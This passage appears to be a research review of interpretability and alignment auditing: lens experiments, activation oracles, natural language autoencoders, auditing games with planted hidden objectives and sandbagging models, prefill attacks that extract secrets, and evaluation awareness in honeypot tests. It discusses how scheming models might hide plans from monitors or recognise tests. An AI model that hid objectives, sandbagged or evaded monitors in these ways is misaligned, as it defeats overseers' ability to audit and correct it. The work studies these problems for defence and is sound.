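Multiplying an activation by *J*, then converting the result into word scores the way the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point. The averaging matters because in any single prompt an activation may promote a word only through some accident of context. The lens can read only part of the activations. The researchers call this part the J-space, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

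For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

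The model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number, because swapping the animals started to work earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. Under the simpler explanation that the "spider" pattern already contains a bit of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

In a second, stricter check, the researchers built representations of the hidden intermediate step without using the lens, then split each one into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from getting back into the J-space.

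Not every task depends on the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the strongest J-space patterns reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

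Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, proposed a further test with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They pointed out that information enters the human workspace suddenly, which an early draft by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown in Claude, and suggested giving the model graded or ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues then added an analysis in which they blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. The early layers tracked the blend smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations jumped to one country or the other. This fits the theory, although the jump also appeared in the activations as a whole, so it isn't specific to the J-space.

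The same commentary includes a partial replication by Nanda and two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to it. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed on Qwen, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so Qwen may just store "France" and "Paris" in related ways. The evidence that other models have such a memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reason with it as Claude does.

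Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to invent a training method. They reasoned that if a model reasons silently with things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it acts the rest of the time. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. In a test where the model had to report on progress after an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it wasn't prompted to reflect. Removing 176 ethics-related patterns from the J-space brought the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such patterns reversed only about half the gain. Nanda likes the method but thinks several other theories could have inspired it, which makes its success weak evidence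 for Gurnee and colleagues' account.

Even with these doubts, this is a more general result than any of the other five. It supports Bau's defence of curiosity, which drew on the story of Galileo's telescope, more than it supports the claim that understanding comes from application. The researchers showed only afterwards that the lens could help with safety audits. In the cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, understanding also tended to come before application. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of analysing image models and then used it to find a better one. This doesn't prove that curiosity is more productive, since projects driven by curiosity that found nothing are much less likely to appear on such lists.

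### Mostly about methods

Google DeepMind's team regards its contributions to safety as mostly methodological and treats facts about models largely as by-products. This weakens the claim that applied work produces understanding.

Knowledge of methods can be hard to separate from knowledge of models. The same simple recipe, subtracting one average from another, works for refusal and for emergent misalignment. It could work so widely only if models store many high-level properties roughly along directions, which is a general but rather shallow fact about models. In his commentary, Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model uses and finding the algorithm that computes them. The lens and the other five findings mostly identify variables. Circuit tracing aims to find the algorithm, but applied work has so far produced little understanding of that kind.

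### Whether scheming would be legible

Google DeepMind hypothesizes that partial methods succeed on the structure in models that is easy to interpret and leave the long tail of messy heuristics unexplained. The findings above fit this hypothesis well, but the same pattern would appear if researchers mainly published what they could interpret. Nanda suspects, for example, that emergent misalignment is easy to detect because its direction is so prominent.

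The J-space results give the hypothesis better support, because multi-step reasoning depended mostly on a small, readable part of the activations. This is encouraging for detecting scheming. A model that has to work out whether anyone is watching, what it could get away with and how to hide it is combining facts in a new situation, the kind of task that seemed to need the J-space.

A model with enough practice at scheming might not need the J-space to do it. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. Across 11 passages, the lens showed almost no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. A model rewarded many thousands of times in training for behaving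 well under test might likewise learn to recognise tests with nothing in the J-space for an auditor to read. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

The lens could also miss a plan that the model does represent there. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, and it lists words without showing how they are related. A list containing "shutdown", "prevent" and "hide" could reflect a plan to prevent the model's own shutdown or a plan to prevent another system from hiding something.

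How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how much scheming would be legible. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and has tools that catch legible scheming 90% of the time and never accuse an honest model. If 80% of schemers would scheme legibly, a clean result lowers the probability to

(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

where 0.28 is the chance that the tools miss a schemer, 1 − 0.8 × 0.9. If only 30% would, the probability falls just to about 0.075. Nobody has an estimate of the real share. Researchers could at least find out which way practice pushes it, by training the same concealed behaviour into a model for longer and longer and checking whether the telltale words fade from the lens while the behaviour stays.

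## Whether interpretability tools build on one another

If applied work mostly produces methods, as Google DeepMind's team believes, its long-term value depends on whether later researchers can build on them. In the strict sense, tools build on one another when an earlier tool makes possible a later result that simpler methods could not have achieved. Reuse alone doesn't show this, because people also reuse tools out of habit. Suppose an AI agent with a new tool solves 60% of a set of cases. If an agent that only prompts the model also solves 60%, the tool adds nothing. If prompting solves 40%, the tool is useful, but it doesn't count as building on its predecessor if researchers could have made it without that predecessor.

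### From sparse autoencoders to agents

Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Google DeepMind publishes ready-made ones, such as Gemma Scope 2 for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Once the SAE features have labels, a language model can act as an interpretability agent. It looks up which features are active at some point in a conversation, reads their labels, and forms a hypothesis about what the model being studied is doing.

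In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn anything from such tools that they couldn't learn by reading the conversation. They began with odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds *min* to a random whole number between 0 and *max* − 1. So randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

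The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit of this sort, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also call a tool up to five times. With SAEs, each call returned the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions in the text. Neither the agent with SAEs nor agents with two newer tools that describe activations in words did better than the agent that only read the conversation. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, nor did leaving Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

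The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The descriptions in words stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is a fairly serious failure, since an explanation of behaviour should help someone predict it. However, the test excludes steering and patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment and revealing the answer. Tools of the same kinds have also helped agents find behaviour that researchers planted.

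### Asking a model about an activation

A longer chain starts with activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. In 2024 two groups used this to read activations, by patching them into a prompt and having the model describe them. Others then trained models to describe activations better.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a placeholder and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At the placeholder, researchers add the activation *v* that they want to read, scaled to the length of the activation *h* already there:

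*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle learns to answer questions from about a million examples. Some questions are about instructions the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are about which words come just before or after the activation's position.

The researchers tested oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One set of models helped users guess a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On models following secret coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The researchers also trained models on facts about invented people and gave them only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

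Training clearly improved on plain patching, but the answers were still wrong most of the time on two of these three tests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often answer even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also did worse than a simple prefill attack that began the user's next message with words like "The secret is".

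Outside these tests, oracles can do much worse. The LessWrong post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes asking an oracle which of two answers a model was about to give. The oracle scored 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It did read something from the activations, though, because it scored 0.45 at recovering the preceding word in a chain of thought, while a language model that saw the same words as the oracle scored 0.20.

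An oracle that can recover text from an activation might reconstruct the prompt and answer from that, in which case anyone with the prompt could answer equally well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether descriptions of activations add anything to what the text already provides. The test with invented people partly avoids this problem, since the prompt contains only a name. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls oracles hard to evaluate for this reason, and finds faults in two of the three kinds of training data.

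### Descriptions without a question

A researcher's question can also suggest its own answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may just say something plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations without being asked a question.

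A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is *ĥ*, and *h̄* is the average activation, the pair's score is

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

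A description that leaves out something important should make *ĥ* worse, so training pushes the verbaliser to include it. Anthropic's NLAs reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, but the score doesn't measure whether a description is true or even readable. The researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, because without that step some early runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising.

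NLAs helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. In another test, they edited a description of a half-finished poem to replace a rabbit with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

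Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false statements about the text at a "substantial" rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Statements about the general theme are true more often than statements about details. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean history named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recur at several neighbouring positions are also more reliable.

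These findings cover only statements about the text, which anyone can check. An auditor needs statements about what the model was thinking, and nobody has an error rate for those. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description may reliably track some state of the model and still misname it. For example, a state that the verbaliser describes as a belief about being tested could be a response to the formatting of benchmarks.

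Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the statements about the text more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true ones. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could usually guess a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself, so the activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it just read the writing. For a small model, NLAs may therefore need to outperform the simpler method of asking a stronger model. Auditors of the most capable model have no stronger model to ask, so NLAs could matter more there.

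### Which links hold

| Later work | Earlier tool it used | How it compared with simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that predict natural behaviour | SAEs, oracles and NLAs | No better than reading the conversation |
| Activation oracles | Patching activations into prompts | Better than patching without training; lost to prompting on one of three secret-keeping tasks |
| Oracles that start from a trained NLA verbaliser | NLAs | Often no better than a cheaper form of training |
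| Checks on NLA descriptions with attribution graphs | Features from SAE research | No comparison |

Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph while investigating why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. One tool produced a hypothesis and an older one helped check it, which is how interpretability tools should build on one another. But the researchers didn't try to reach the same conclusion by simpler means, such as testing whether the model accepted the calculator's answers to sums too hard for it to do alone.

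The researchers also hoped that NLA training would give oracles a head start. It helped compared with no preparation, but training a model to reproduce the words before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute.

NLAs also probably did not need oracles to exist first. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, two years before *Activation Oracles*, and another researcher independently arrived at a closely related method while Anthropic was developing its own. Both lines of work draw on patching and on increasingly capable language models, so their similarities may reflect these shared sources more than the influence of one on the other.

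Other researchers are at least reusing NLAs. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* announced the release of its code and an interface for open models. By October, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had applied the method to differences between activations.

### The trap

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that few interpretability tools build on one another because a tool survives only if it beats black-box methods that take less compute. NLAs take a lot of compute, since they write about 500 tokens for each activation, and covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million. The post says NLAs could fail both at explaining models and at improving a safety metric. They explain little because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and they are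 risky as monitors because they may describe reasoning that never took place. The post recommends that researchers commit to either understanding models or improving the metric.

The argument is stronger if some tools are useful only because later tools build on them. Suppose prompting scores 60 on a task, a new tool scores 55, and a second tool built on the new one would score 75. If researchers dropped every tool that scored below 60, they would never build the second one. SAEs could be an example. They did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, but attribution graphs use features that came out of SAE research. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues concede part of this argument, writing that oracles give up the ability to "build cumulative understanding" of how models process information.

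Google DeepMind's approach partly answers this objection, since it leaves room for exploration and for complicated methods that work. A pragmatist could add that metrics sometimes measure understanding. The test with edited prompts checks whether an explanation helps someone predict behaviour, which is a reasonable measure of at least one kind of understanding, and the tools did badly on it.

Baselines also keep researchers from overrating their own tools. In the study that tested the agents, Karvonen and colleagues revisited four published cases in which NLAs had helped explain a behaviour, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of hypotheses but does not eliminate it. Investigators still have to choose which of several guesses to pursue, and Opus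 may have already known about one of the four findings, that models plan their rhymes, because Anthropic had published it in 2025.

The post's advice to choose one standard therefore seems too strong, but the concern it raises about which research survives is reasonable. Comparing a tool with a baseline is a good way to decide whether to use it now, but a worse way to decide whether to keep developing it, especially when someone can name the later tool that would depend on it.

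Researchers also replace methods quickly. They first applied SAEs to language models in 2023, and Google DeepMind deprioritised them in March 2025. NLAs followed activation oracles by five months. Fast replacement would do little harm if the lessons carried over, but researchers had to learn again with NLAs, as they had with SAEs, that a better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful tool. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions became less informative about how a model solved maths problems after the early part of training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

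### Models that reason in vectors

Oracles and NLAs learn to read vectors from ordinary text, so they may be less suited to models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words than their ability to read vectors suggests. An NLA's first training examples are summaries of the words that came before an activation, and a long series of reasoning vectors has no such words to summarise. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests that verbalisers may need to train on the same kind of data as the model they inspect. For a model that reasons in vectors, researchers would have to include those vectors in the training data without knowing what most of them mean.

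Some of the reasoning may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which might be unable to name the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. Mistakes would also be harder to notice. At present, readers who see a description misquote the prompt know to be careful with the rest of it, but they would have no similar way to spot a misdescribed vector.

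If a model has a different design, the recipes for training these tools seem more likely to work on it than the trained tools themselves. Researchers have made oracles for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Claude models, and the main phase of NLA training for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half), which a large laboratory could afford for each new model. But these are all language models of broadly the same type. Circuit tracing depends more on the details of that type, because it replaces the MLP layers and holds the attention patterns fixed. The tools that reveal least about mechanism may therefore be the easiest to adapt. Researchers could start to test this by training a verbaliser on a model that reasons in vectors, giving the model two-step questions with a known intermediate answer, and checking whether the verbaliser names that answer more often than a language model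 that sees only the question.

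## Hidden objectives planted on purpose as a test

Researchers practise auditing on models in which they have planted an objective, because nobody can check an audit of a real model against a known answer. If the auditors find nothing in a model with a planted objective, the researchers know that the auditors missed it.

Both sides of the dispute can use models with deliberately planted objectives. Google DeepMind's team treats finding the objective as a proxy task. For researchers who want full understanding, it tests whether their account of a network is complete, since a complete account would include the goal behind the network's behaviour. Chris Olah and several of the people who later developed circuit tracing co-wrote the best-known study of this type.

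### Four teams and one objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran that exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers regardless of quality, for example, the other model can raise its score by padding. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports 52 such biases in the exercise. Marks's team planted the objective partly by using synthetic documents, written specially for the training, and also trained the model not to disclose it.

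The objective was a sensible choice because a real model could easily pick up something similar by accident. It is also harder to find than a single bad habit, because an auditor might notice several odd things about the model's answers without working out what they have in common.

*AuditBench* reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* adds that tens of researcher-hours were not always enough. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, because the 95% confidence interval for three successes out of four runs from about 19% to 99%.

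Google DeepMind's team lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks SAEs have proved useful for, and considers the exercise great work. But the team objects that auditors could search the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a fancy search. An auditor could find an SAE feature that seemed out of place, look up which documents activated it, and read the objective there.

Developers have their own training data, so letting auditors search it is realistic. The test may still be unrealistic because the data contained texts that gave the objective away. A model that learned to please its graders through millions of small rewards would have no such texts in its training data, so the search would find nothing. The team says it is highly unclear whether these solutions would work on a hidden objective that nobody planted.

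Human auditors can also play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh each time. A single agent won the same game in about 13% of runs, and combining several agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. Looking inside the model evidently helped, but the agents also relied on the same searchable data that Google DeepMind had warned about.

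### Secrets that a model uses and denies

A smaller secret makes it easier to compare tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first hinted at a secret word, the second followed coded instructions, and the third answered personal questions as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on models of the first two kinds.

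The auditor was a second language model, smaller than the one under study, because auditors of frontier models may one day be less capable than the models they inspect. The auditor received a prompt, the reply, and whatever one tool had extracted, then guessed the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for.

On ordinary questions, information from inside the model usually helped a lot. One tool was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. Its word lists generally helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, probably because the secrets were themselves words or short facts. The same kind of information from the original models, which had not yet learned any secrets, was mostly useless or misleading, so the signal came from the planted knowledge.

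When someone asked for the secret directly, black-box methods did better than white-box methods. One was the prefill attack, which started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is". Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both exposed the secret more than 90% of the time when it was the coded instructions or the user's gender. White-box methods also improved on reading the refusal alone, but by less.

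Cywiński and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can refuse a question without representing the answer. If the secret word is "gold", the model needs "gold" to compose a hint, but not to say that it can't help. An auditor who examines activations during a refusal may therefore be searching where the secret isn't present. The same problem could arise with a schemer that has no current opportunity to act on its goal, so auditors need to choose carefully what the model is doing when they look.

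None of the methods worked well on the word-game models when the question was direct. An earlier draft of the study had reported much better results for white-box methods on these models. The researchers had trained the models almost entirely on conversations about the secret word, which pushed their activations towards the word even when it wasn't relevant. When the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the white-box advantage largely disappeared. The white-box methods had mostly detected a side effect of how the researchers planted the secret, so the earlier draft made interpretability look better at finding secrets than it was.

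### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to avoid depending on one way of planting a behaviour. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half the models learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from example conversations. Within each half, models received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

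The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
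|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes passages for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes openings for the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program, Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

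Without the helper, the three best techniques did no better than plain chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue a passage, the agent never did. The helper mattered because it produced many varied inputs without the agent having to think of them.

The top method also leads partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when given raw text to continue. On these models, the method succeeded 86.6% of the time with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on conversations. The suspicious documents in the first game created much the same problem, except that here it helped a black-box method.

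White-box tools helped most on the easiest models. Among document-trained models with weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and lowered the success rate by three or four points when the training against confession was stronger. Black-box methods did better overall, but neither kind helped much on the hardest quarter of the models, where the average success rate across all tools was 22.2% and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

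Individual cases were more encouraging for interpretability. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. An agent using only plain chat discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. An agent with SAEs noticed features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, the agent succeeded in 14. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so discovering the behaviour did not require looking inside the model.

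Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool exposed this behavior. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model kept writing as people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the hidden behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model.

Sometimes a tool supplied good evidence and the agent failed to use it. SAEs on the model that cheated at programming found features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Steering towards honesty did more harm than good, because the steered models admitted to misbehaviour they did not engage in and the agent followed up the false confessions. A more capable agent than Haiku might use the same evidence better, and Sheshadri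 and colleagues expect some of the gap to close as agents improve.

The test was generous. The agent was told there was something to find, and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. A developer who receives ten guesses about a model still has to work out which, if any, is true.

### When some of the suspects are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that penalised false accusations, run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A blue team had to work out which of a red team's five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. Developers use such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove they could do better. The other three were honest, although two of them had harmless oddities meant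 to look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model honest would have got three right. It accused all three honest models of underperforming, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers.

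Most of the team's mistakes came from reading transcripts and prompting. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's wrong answers, which looked like a weaker model's ordinary errors. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability sometimes improved an honest model more than they improved Cedar. Another honest model, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, and the team accused it partly because it performed poorly for its apparent size.

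The probes did better. The blue team trained them to tell from a model's activations whether it was pretending to be an honest person or a dishonest one. They gave high readings on Cedar across many of the tests, a more consistent pattern than on any other model. But the team didn't trust them, because probes also gave high readings on honest text that contained double negatives, and the team had no good way to correct for this. A probe on the other underperformer, Oak, failed altogether, which the team discovered by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that the readings didn't rise.

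This is the clearest case here of methods that use a model's internals outperforming black-box methods, but the auditors still reached the wrong conclusion. They lacked a reason to believe the probe when all the other evidence pointed the other way. A fuller understanding of what the probe was measuring might have given them one, which is a point in favour of the ambitious programme. Taylor and colleagues later found that looking more closely at which words set off the probes would have helped, but probably not enough to make the team very confident.

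In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a test and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it correctly. The team also cleared one of the honest models but became less suspicious of Oak, so it finished with two of the five models correct. It had run out of time to try the method on the one kind of task where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

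Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was underperforming. A developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before they measure dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect underperformance. It would be hard to use the same method against a hidden objective, because developers would need an example of the right behaviour in the situation where the objective matters, and they may not know what that situation is.

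The rules for winning probably led the blue team to overstate its confidence. The researchers also caution that one team and a few models can't establish detection rates, and that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform on their own.

### Good imitations or quirks

The comments on Google DeepMind's announcement discussed whether any of this applies to real hidden objectives. The commenter who had proposed teaching a model about prefill attacks thought that problems built to resemble future ones would usually be more useful than present-day problems that happen to resemble them. Future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, and researchers can already give a model some of these properties.

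The team replied that current models already have some awareness of being tested, and that researchers can make evaluating a model require a lot of resources without training it. It prefers to use a good proxy in a real model whenever one is available, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. It is less keen on general imitations of a misaligned future model, because the imitations' quirks may not generalise.

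The commenter largely agreed, but still thought that researchers who develop methods currently learn more from adding artificial properties than from solving everyday problems. The remaining disagreement, about how to divide researchers' time, is fairly narrow. A tool that finds planted objectives may not find real ones, though, and later experiments give several reasons to doubt that it will.

Training on a narrow topic leaves marks that are unusually easy to read. *Diff Mining* describes a method that runs the trained model and its original version on the same unrelated text and averages the difference in their activations:

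*d* = average of (*a* after training − *a* before training)

If the training covered only one subject, *d* tends to point towards that subject even when the text is about something else. Steering the model with *d* can then make it produce material like its training data. The researchers who developed the method concluded that models trained this narrowly are unrealistically easy to detect and make poor benchmarks. A real objective would probably emerge over long and varied training, so *d*, as an average difference, would mix it with thousands of other things the model had learned.

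Results also vary with the training recipe. A model organism's interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology", according to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). AuditBench's differently trained groups of models all had the same 14 behaviours, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. A tool could look twice as good just because its developers tested it on the easier group.

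These problems don't all make planted objectives easier to find than real ones, so people can't treat the published detection rates as upper limits. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it. A real model that reasoned about whether to underperform might be easier to catch, because its chain of thought could reveal its plan, or harder, if it noticed the auditors' methods and adapted.

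A model may be unable to describe an objective planted in it. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about itself unreliably, whether or not researchers have given it a secret objective. The yes-or-no questions in the test included whether the model had a hidden objective and whether that objective was to maximise paperclips. If the model can't identify the true answer, a lie detector may fail because a wrong answer isn't a lie. The detector might still work on a schemer that could identify what it was hiding.

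In the most direct comparison so far, by Karvonen and colleagues, interpretability tools didn't help agents with behaviours that nobody had planted. Those agents had to predict the effect of an edited prompt, not find a hidden goal, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that weren't planted. Work on more realistic model organisms continues, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) is among the latest examples.

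### What a clean audit is worth

Start, as in the calculation about legible scheming, with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and a tool that never accuses an innocent model. If the tool detects a fraction *t* of real hidden goals and finds nothing in this model, the remaining probability is

P(hidden goal | clean audit) = 0.1 × (1 − *t*) / (0.1 × (1 − *t*) + 0.9)

If a tool catches 90% of real cases, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If the tool catches 30%, the chance falls only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%, so the audit gives developers little reassurance.

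If the tool caught 90% of planted goals, developers could conclude that the risk is 1% only if it were equally good at finding goals that nobody planted. If it detects only 30% of those, the risk is about seven times as high as they think, and the audit report would look the same. Success rates within AuditBench differ by at least as much, from 86.6% for the best method on one group of models to 22.2% for the average tool on another.

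Auditors who thought the two rates equally likely could use the average, 60%, which leaves a risk of about 4%. A second audit with the same tool would lower the risk if the first one missed the goal by bad luck, but not if the tool can't detect goals of that type.

False alarms make matters worse. If the tool catches 90% of hidden goals but also accuses half of all innocent models, a clean result leaves a risk of about 2%, which is still good. But an accusation raises the risk only from 10% to

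0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 17%

and a developer may reasonably hesitate to withdraw a model on that basis. The blue team that accused three honest models out of three shows that this isn't a remote possibility.

Auditing more planted objectives would measure their detection rate more precisely, and varying how researchers plant them would show how much that rate can change. But to measure the detection rate for objectives nobody planted, auditors need models that developed a problem without anyone intending it, and an independent way to confirm what the problem was.

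## Deception and evaluation awareness in production models

Researchers have found several problems in production models that nobody deliberately introduced, but they have seldom had an independent way to confirm the causes. The best-studied of these problems is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### A model that passed every test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 honeypot tests, each of which gave the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them. But in more than 80% of the tests it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so the results don't show what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

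Anthropic's researchers compared the finished model with earlier versions. Some SAE features had become more active on these tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers also exaggerated the differences between the new model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by adjusting the score that the model gives each possible next token:

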